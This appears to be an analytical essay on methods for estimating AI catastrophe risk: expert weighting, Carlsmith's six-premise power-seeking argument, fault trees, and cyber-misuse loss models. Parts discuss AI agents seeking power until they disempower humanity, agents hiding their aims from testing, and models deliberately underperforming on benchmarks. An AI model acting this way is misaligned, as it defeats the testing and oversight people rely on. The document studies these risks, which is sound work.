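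The analyst also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. She chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. This often leaves few experts with any weight. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which two of nine experts received all the weight. It also reports that, across 33 studies, only 87 of 322 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. In 15 of the 33, a single expert received all the weight under one common version of the method, so the pooled figure was one person's view. The experts were all established in their fields, so these results are a good reason to test people before relying on their ranges.

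### Tests on other questions

In early tests, the classical model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests used Cooke's own measure of success and the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the pooled forecast on the rest.

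*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the first attempts at cross-validation, which had mixed results. Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the test to 40. Cooke objects that removing one question at a time biases the test against his method. Removing a question gives more weight to experts who did badly on it, and the analyst then scores the pooled forecast on that question.

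Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur less than once in a million tries.

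Performance weights won overall mostly because they gave narrower ranges, which earn a higher information score. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated expert. When the two scores were multiplied, the extra information more than made up for the slightly worse calibration. That trade is sensible for a manager who needs a usable range, but less attractive for someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a disaster. Cooke co-wrote both of the larger tests, and both used his measure of success.

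### No seed question for catastrophe

The main objection to using the classical model for AI catastrophe is that no question with a known answer resembles a question about AI catastrophe. Colson and Cooke say that seed questions should be closely related to the questions of interest, and that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field. They also caution that there may be no one with predictive expertise about outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the similar point that experts may know AI systems well but have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence.

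An organiser could use seed questions about next year's benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue or the number of reported AI incidents, but these might do little to resolve disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions whose outcomes were known, so such seed questions would probably have given the two groups similar weight and left their disagreement about extinction unchanged.

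Such questions would also be closely linked. If AI progressed faster than everyone expected, benchmark scores, revenue and incidents could all be higher than predicted, and a careful expert would miss several answers for the same reason. The calibration formula treats these as separate failures. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the questions were linked, compared with the expected rate of about 5%. In three social science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

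Even if the questions are independent, there may be too few of them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most of the 33 studies used ten seed questions, which is enough to identify someone whose ranges miss the truth more often than not, but too few to rank good experts reliably.

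This suggests a more modest use for seed questions, screening out people who are bad at judging their own uncertainty. Results with language models are consistent with this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. Their advantage was clearest when the panel included unreliable models, and simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong.

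### When one figure hides the disagreement

Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* If "effectively zero" means one in a million, the mean of their estimates is 49.5% and the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 1%, but both men would reject either figure.

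The same thing happens with larger groups whose answers cluster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field's survey as finding two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. If five experts from the first camp say 1% and five from the second say 40%, the mean and the median are both 20.5%. Most readers would take that figure as a sign of moderate concern, although no expert in the group is moderately concerned.

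Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is even more misleading. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert who is 90% sure a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. The average of their ranges runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals and covers only values both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two distributions instead keeps both peaks, so a reader can see that the experts disagree.

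A pooled figure for two camps also depends on how many people the organisers invited from each. If equal numbers of experts say 1% and 40%, the mean is 20.5%, but with eight at 1% and two at 40% it falls to 8.8%, without any new evidence about AI. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side by design, so an average over all 22 would have reflected that decision as much as the evidence.

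*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI risk modellers report uncertainty explicitly. The simplest way to do this for expert forecasts is to publish every answer, without names, on a scale where each step is ten times the last. An ordinary scale would put 0.001% and 0.5% in the same bar, and superforecasters' answers about extinction in the 2022 tournament differed by many powers of ten. If the answers form clusters, the organisers can add each cluster's median and its members' main reasons.

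A decision-maker who still needs one number can take a weighted mean, weighting each camp by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she gives the 1% camp a 70% chance and the 40% camp 30%, her figure is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%. Someone who trusts the camps equally will get 20.5% from the same answers, and the two can then argue about which camp's picture of AI is more plausible.

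## Models that multiply the steps of an argument

People who disagree about which picture of AI is more plausible can split the picture into steps and give each step its own probability. The best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Such a catastrophe does not require human extinction.

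Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly well what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that such systems, here called strategic agents, would seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

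### Six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
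| 4 | Some agents in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and says he gives them to help people disagree productively. For premise 2, he leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do most of the work and nobody needs strategic agents. His 40% for premise 3 is fairly low because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, unless they hide their aims. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of disempowering everyone.

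*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently. It drops the 2070 deadline and replaces an understanding of power with a narrower property, which is whether AI systems know that they are AI systems and can tell if they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this property in existing models.

### Why each probability has to be conditional

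The probability that six events all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. A forecaster who instead multiplies six probabilities, each estimated without assuming that the earlier events happened, will usually get the wrong answer.

In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and a disaster requires three failures. Each failure has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one, so each has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%. But the chance of all three failures is 0.8% in the careful world and 51.2% in the careless one, which averages to 26%.

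Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right result because they rise along the chain. The first failure is evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of the second to 68%. After two failures, the chance of the third is 76%. Carlsmith reasons the same way about premise 4. He thinks large failures become much more likely if there are strong incentives to build strategic agents and safe ones are much harder to build.

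### How much the result moves

If Carlsmith had given ten percentage points more to each of the first five premises and 100% to the last, the result would have been

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.127

or about 13%. Ten points less on all six gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether their own opinion of premise 3 is closer to 30%, 40% or 50%, yet small shifts of this kind, all in the same direction, change the result eightfold.

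Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the premises. As the calculation above shows, small changes to several premises could account for the increase.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, invited outside reviews, and twelve reviewers let it publish their probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3% and a mean of about 17%. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with those of two reviewers whose estimates were far apart, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. The last column gives the median answers of 21 superforecasters whom the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited in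 2023 to answer the same questions.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic agents possible | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe agents much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
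| Overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Reviewers' overall estimates did not have to equal the product of their answers to the individual premises, and Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to only 44%. Even so, his product is about two million times Thorstad's. The two nearly agree on premise 1 and agree exactly on premise 6. Most of the gap comes from premise 3, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and premise 5, where they differ by a factor of 190. They would therefore gain little by arguing about when powerful AI will arrive. Splitting the argument into steps shows where they disagree, which their overall estimates alone would not, and I think this is the best reason to do it.

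The superforecasters' answers on individual premises are also more informative than their overall estimate of 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The typical superforecaster, then, expected people to contain AI failures, but was not sceptical about powerful AI or the difficulty of making it safe. Carlsmith did not move far towards their view. He found most of their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much weight to give their forecasting record on such long-range questions.

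### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a long list of steps makes a conclusion look less likely than it is. One cause is that people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can give at most 53% to a conclusion with six steps and 12% to one with twenty, however strong the evidence. Another cause is the mistake in the careful-and-careless example. People struggle to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened, so they don't raise the probabilities of the later steps enough.

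Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to strategic agents becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. The similarity is weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

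His better reply is that a forecaster who gives one direct probability for the whole story can easily make the opposite mistake and overlook how many things have to go wrong. For this reason, he wrote in a forum discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, that he does not see giving up on sub-claims as a solution. The AI Impacts surveys give his worry some support, because their figures for loss of control are higher than those for AI risk in general.

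Two reviewers, Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, might be the outcome that requires many things to go right. If a forecaster is about 80% confident in any step that sounds plausible, her estimate depends on which outcome she breaks into steps. Listing five steps to catastrophe and multiplying gives a 33% chance of catastrophe, while listing five steps to safety gives a 33% chance of safety and so a 67% chance of catastrophe.

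Working through both lists is a useful test because a person with consistent probabilities would get the same total from each. Carlsmith did this and got about 95% for avoiding catastrophe, although the doubts about his three-premise version apply here too. If a forecaster gets two very different totals, at least one of her answers is wrong, but the error could be in either list. People who cite the fallacy sometimes assume that the higher total is right without showing why.

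### Routes outside the chain and shared causes

A catastrophe can also happen when one of the premises is false. Someone might build a strategic agent out of curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so, or release a dangerous one by accident. An AI system that lacks one of the three properties might also seek power. The product is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

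Carlsmith deliberately leaves out other dangers, including people using obedient AI systems to seize power or do great harm. His 5% estimate therefore covers only his scenario, and quoting it as his estimate of all existential risk from AI is a mistake. Lifland, who estimated both, gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario and between 35% and 40% to an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

Causes that premises share are harder to deal with. Kokotajlo noted that much of the optimism about several premises depends on warning shots, meaning smaller AI failures that frighten people into acting. If none comes in time, developers will probably deploy more dangerous agents, those agents will do more damage, and governments will be slower to stop them. Careful conditional probabilities can allow for this in the central estimate, but testing that estimate by changing one premise at a time will miss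 it, because the absence of warning shots would change several premises together. Carlsmith also drew each premise's probability at random from a range. This gave a somewhat narrower spread than 1% to 40%, and he cautions that it misses some of these correlations.

### Distributions in place of single values

A forecaster who says 40% may think that anything from 10% to 80% is defensible. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates tries to carry this uncertainty through every step of the argument. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker interested in AI risk.

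Bates first surveyed 42 readers of online forums, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginal experts. The respondents answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that had no 2070 deadline and treated deliberate misuse separately. Bates then used a computer to pick one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiply the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

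Without the spread, the survey implied a risk of 18.7%. In about half of the 5,000 simulations, the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% it was 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe is probably below 3%, and that most forecasters had overestimated it because they ignored how uncertain the steps were.

The results are skewed because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no later answer can raise it, since even 100% leaves the product unchanged. But skew alone does not reduce the average. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of these are below 10%, but the mean of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers, 50% and 50%. The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a probability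 of 12.5%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes almost entirely from switching to a different average, and the simulation cannot justify that switch.

Whether that choice is right depends on what the simulations represent. In the comments on *Dissolving AI risk*, one reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds is meaningful. If the four products represent equally likely ways the world might be, the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, 25%. Similarly, someone handed one of four guns at random, with those chances of going off, has a 25% chance of being shot, even though most of the guns are fairly safe.

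Another reader defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from people who are about equally well informed. If so, the spread represents disagreement between people, and the simulation should not mix their answers. Suppose the answers in the example came from an optimist who said 10% to both questions and a pessimist who said 90% to both. Half of the simulated forecasts combine an answer from each, and neither person believes those forecasts. Their own forecasts are 1% and 81%, which have a mean of 41% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 17%. Both are well above the results from mixing their answers. Bates acknowledges that the method is very fragile when answers are correlated.

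The share of "low-risk worlds" depends on how many optimists answered the survey, just as a pooled figure for two camps does, so I don't think the 1.6% should replace the higher figure. The distribution is still useful to a funder who may want different plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and would pay to find out which one she is in. She could start by asking whether people could stop a misbehaving AI system from growing powerful enough to take over. Non-experts gave this roughly even odds, while the self-described experts gave it only about one in four. The two groups mostly agreed on the other steps.

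### Trees with several branches

A single chain has no place for alternatives. A fault tree does: it works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of events that could cause it, joined by "and" and "or". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a superintelligence that arises when an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Catastrophe requires all of the following:

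- superintelligence of this kind is possible;
- people build the first self-improving system;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Below these conditions, the tree branches. For example, people could build the first system to a new design or by copying a human brain in software, and either would be enough. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A chain that included only one route would give 10%.

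Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought most of the quantities were too uncertain. They were also unsure of some of the model's structure, and at two points in the part about safe goals they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" because nobody knows how the safety measures combine. Better estimates of how likely each measure is to fail would not settle this. If two independent measures each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 4% when both must fail and 36% when one failure is enough.

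The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project takes branching further. It builds on a map of the field's disagreements that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah made in 2019, and it tries to show how the answer to one disputed question affects many others. A shared cause, such as warning shots, can then appear once in the model and feed into every step it affects. This approach requires many more judgements, and the people making them will be no better informed than Carlsmith's reviewers were.

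### From collapse or loss of control to extinction

Human extinction is not among Carlsmith's premises. Barrett and Baum assume, for their model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If that is right, Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 is far too high. A reader who wants the probability of extinction has to add steps to either model.

Sienicki and Sienicki set out what those steps would have to establish. They treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints that can overlap.

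| Starting point | Claimed endpoint | What the argument still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation has collapsed | The collapse is irreversible | Survivors have lost for good the knowledge, organisation or resources they need to rebuild |
| Civilisation has collapsed | Extinction | Something also kills the people who depend least on modern infrastructure, and they cannot adapt |
| AI systems make the important decisions | Permanent disempowerment | People no longer have any realistic way to take those decisions back |
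| Humanity is permanently disempowered | Extinction | A further process kills everyone, since disempowered people could remain numerous and prosperous |

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims came true. But if AI systems were in charge by then, people could see that and might still disagree about whether it was permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki say about collapse, a failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

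Their formula for the total also keeps apart two kinds of route. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, *E* any of the three endpoints, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all three after such a catastrophe. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

With invented values of 10% for *C* and 90% for *Q*, the first term is 1%. The second term is the chance of gradual disempowerment without any such disaster. If it is 2%, it makes up two-thirds of the total, and a chain that starts with a disaster would leave it out.

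Carlsmith gives a 5.4% probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070. If extinction followed in half of those cases, this path would contribute 2.7 percentage points to the probability of extinction, and if it followed in a tenth, about 0.5 points. The extinction could come after 2070, so these figures are not probabilities of extinction by that date. They also exclude extinction by other routes, such as an engineered virus released by people.

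## Engineering risk models filled with expert judgement

Carlsmith's chain has six steps and follows a single route to disaster. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to combine many routes, and they have spent half a century estimating the risk of accidents too rare to estimate from past cases alone. Several groups have recently applied their methods to AI. The resulting models are more detailed than Carlsmith's but cover much narrower harms, mainly losses from cyberattacks, measured in dollars a year. Most of the numbers for AI's effect are still based on judgement.

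### Trees for a nuclear reactor

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, as in Barrett and Baum's model of superintelligence. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe that drains a reactor's coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails.

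Suppose, with invented figures, that such a break has a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year. The reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough, and each has a 5% chance of failing. Both need a backup power supply, which has a 0.75% chance of failing. The fault tree for "no emergency cooling" then has two branches joined by "or". Either both pumps fail (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%) or the power does (0.75%), which comes to about 1%. The analyst puts this 1% into the event tree. If the building around the reactor then has a 10% chance of leaking, the yearly chance of a radioactive release is

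0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Nobody has to observe a release to calculate this. Pipes, pumps and power supplies fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and the trees combine those counts. They also show that the power supply contributes three times as much to the danger as the pumps do.

### Failures that nobody can list

The method works only if analysts can list the main ways a system might fail before it does. They can largely do this for a reactor, where a valve, for example, has one job and can stick open or closed. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption fits AI poorly, because general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings, their errors can look like correct answers, and nobody can fully follow how they reach a decision. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers do not assemble an AI model from parts that people designed. An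 automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model fits its training data, so analysts have no blueprint they could use to list possible failures.

Leaving a route out of a tree has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Modellers can allow for unlisted routes with a "leak" term. If the listed routes have a combined probability of 10% and the leak is 5%, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%. But the leak stands for routes nobody has thought of, so its size is a guess. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero in their own models for simplicity.

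Cyberattacks are easier to model than most AI risks, because people have attacked computers for decades and a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, lists the steps attackers usually take. This is one reason the most developed AI risk models are about cybersecurity.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues' six-step method, published in December 2025, is meant to support claims such as "if an AI model scores above this level, the expected yearly damage will very probably exceed $1 billion".

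Analysts first choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues listed 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. They discarded implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and looked for scenarios that had been common in the past or in which AI seemed likely to help most.

The second step splits each scenario into three parts: how often someone tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. For deliberate misuse, the first part is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year. The chance of success is broken into a chain of steps, each with a probability conditional on the step before. Splitting these steps further does not always help. Narrower steps are easier to judge and to match with a test, but an expert who judges a whole step at once can allow for ways of completing it that a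 list of sub-steps would miss.

Third, the analysts estimate each quantity without AI, mostly from statistics and past incidents, and an outside specialist reviews the results. In one test of whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he disputed all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

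The fourth step is to choose benchmarks that can indicate how much AI would change each quantity. The benchmarks must include some tasks that the best available models still fail, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which is more dangerous.

Experts then use the IDEA protocol to link the benchmark to the real world. For each quantity, they consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they answer roughly this question: if this were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve, how likely would a criminal group with full access to the model be to complete this step of the attack? Their answers are points on a curve that converts test scores into probabilities, so the curve consists entirely of judgements. When a company releases a new model, analysts can measure its score and read the estimate off the curve.

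In the last step, the analysts turn each expert's best guess and range into a distribution and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

### An invented attack

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at a certain attack, and each attempt has to get through three steps with chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A successful attack costs $5 million. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

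0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04

so attackers can expect four successes a year, and the expected loss is $20 million. Now suppose AI raises the three chances to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and the number of attempts to 150. The chance of success becomes 0.09, the expected number of successes 13.5, and the expected loss $67.5 million. No input has grown by more than half, yet the loss is 3.4 times as high.

An analyst can also use logarithms to work out how much each change contributed, because the inputs multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The number of attempts rose by a factor of 1.5, and ln 1.5 is a third of ln 3.375, so the extra attempts account for a third of the increase. The third step became 1.5 times as likely, which accounts for another third, and the first two steps together account for the rest.

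All of this treats the inputs as known. Suppose instead that for each input in the case without AI, the analyst is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of 1.5 of her central estimate. The number of attempts, for example, is probably between 67 and 150. If the errors are unrelated and roughly symmetrical on a scale of ratios, the result widens as she admits uncertainty about more of the inputs:

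| Inputs the analyst is unsure about | 90% range for the expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| None | exactly $20 million |
| Attempts | $13–30 million |
| Attempts and harm | $11–35 million |
| Attempts, harm and one step | $10–40 million |
| Attempts, harm and two steps | $9–45 million |
| All five | $8–50 million |

The average of the simulated losses also rises, to about $23 million, because the range extends further above $20 million than below it.

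Applying the same uncertainty to the case with AI gives a range of roughly $27 million to $167 million, which overlaps with the range without AI. The overlap does not imply that AI may have made no difference, because an error in the estimated cost of a successful attack would change both totals by the same factor and leave the 3.4-fold increase unchanged. The ratio can therefore be more reliable than either total.

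In this example, as in Murray and colleagues' simulations, the range shows uncertainty about the average annual loss. It is not a forecast of next year's losses, which could fall above or below that average. Even if all five inputs were exactly right and the attempts were independent, about one year in sixty would have no successful attacks, and about one in twenty would have eight or more, costing at least $40 million.

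### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compared expected losses without AI, with the best AI models of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task the team had selected from two cybersecurity benchmarks. The best results at the time were 55% of all tasks on one benchmark and 12.5% on the other.

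The estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the 2025 AI models, most of all for amateur phishing. Losses were higher still with the hypothetical model. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a great deal in some scenarios and little in others, while the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so better data on just one of them would leave the totals very uncertain.

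The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The estimates came from a language model playing five cybersecurity experts, and its written reasons suggested that the AI tools of 2025 might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall came instead from the model's ranges, which were often much narrower than those in the estimates without AI. Narrower ranges can lower an average by themselves.

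The mean of a PERT distribution gives the best guess four times the weight of each extreme, so it can fall even when the best guess rises, if the upper extreme drops far enough. Suppose the ransom without AI has a best guess of $1 million and extremes of zero and $20 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. With AI, the estimator raises the best guess to $1.2 million but puts the extremes at $0.2 million and $4 million, and the mean falls to $1.5 million. AI then reduces the loss in the model by more than half, although the estimator thinks it makes the typical ransom bigger. The same effect may have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

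Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, with ranges and reasons. Because this was so much work, the researchers used simulated experts for the other scenarios. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, two gaps of that size would make the total lower by a factor of eleven. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates could indeed be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

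The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low. Nobody has observed the true values, however, so the nine human experts may instead have been too worried. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published so that specialists could point out any they think are wrong.

### Networks for risk thresholds

AI companies often set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and many define them with words such as "meaningful" or "significant" assistance to attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Jackson, Raman and four others, proposes replacing these words with a probability that the risk has become intolerable. This approach combines all the factors relevant to the threshold, including AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and the state of defences, whereas Murray and colleagues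 follow one attack from start to finish.

The tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Here is such a table for an invented threshold with two causes:

| AI model can run the attack | Defences | Chance that the risk is over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 60% |
| Yes | Strong | 20% |
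| No | Weak | 10% |
| No | Strong | 1% |

If there is a 30% chance that the AI model can run the attack and, separately, a 40% chance that defences are weak, the risk has a 14% chance of being over the threshold. If a test shows that the model can run the attack, that figure rises to 36%. If an audit then finds that defences are strong, it drops to 20%. The calculation also works backwards. Someone who knew only the original figures and that the risk was over the threshold could conclude that there was a 77% chance that the model could run the attack.

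A real network would have many more variables, and the final variable might have four states, from "low" to "intolerable". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* sketches the part on AI-written phishing and lists the data it would need. The network is still a plan, and much of the work of filling in the probabilities remains.

Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows in the table, so three causes need eight rows and ten need 1,024, which is more probabilities than a panel of experts will estimate carefully. A common shortcut is to have the experts estimate only the chance that each cause would produce the effect by itself, then combine these estimates as in an "or" gate. Ten causes then need only ten numbers. But the shortcut assumes that the causes act separately. In the example, it would replace the 60% in the top row with about 27%, because it cannot represent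 how much more dangerous a capable AI model is when defences are weak.

Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain feedback loops, since no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. In practice, attack and defence form such a loop, because successful attacks prompt companies to improve their defences and attackers then change their methods. Modellers can represent the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for every month or year, with arrows running forward in time, but each copy needs its own probabilities. Without these copies, the network describes only one moment, and somebody has to keep revising it.

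Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation can be used together, and where records are missing, both depend on the same experts. Murray and colleagues, for example, arrange experts' estimates in Bayesian networks and run Monte Carlo simulations on them. The proposal therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it presents Bayesian networks as better suited to scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically requires historical records. The bigger difference is in purpose. Murray and colleagues kept their networks simple enough to calculate a total loss, so they cannot use them to reason backwards from one step of an attack to another.

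### Inputs that move together

Any two of the five inputs in the invented attack might be linked, which makes ten possible links. The ransomware scenario has ten inputs and so 45 pairs, and *n* inputs form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the inputs are independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too.

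The range is wider if errors in the inputs are positively correlated. The example's range of $8–50 million assumed that errors in different inputs would partly cancel out. If one error, such as a general tendency to overrate criminals, pushed all five inputs in the same direction, the factors of 1.5 would multiply in full (1.5⁵ = 7.6), and the range would be $2.6–152 million. Murray and colleagues partly account for this by taking all the inputs in each simulated run from the same expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together. Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's argument mixed answers from different people, which removed these correlations.

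Other links change the average itself. Criminals probably attack more often when attacks are more likely to work. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In the first, criminals make 50 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. In the second, they make 150, each with a 6% chance. The averages are 100 attempts and 4%, as in the example, and multiplying them gives four successes a year. But the first scenario has one success and the second has nine, so the true average is five, and the expected loss is $25 million instead of $20 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this link out.

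The most serious link between the scenarios may be that all nine risk models start from benchmark scores. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate will be too low, and comparing the nine results will not reveal the error. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if analysts included it, would outweigh every other input.

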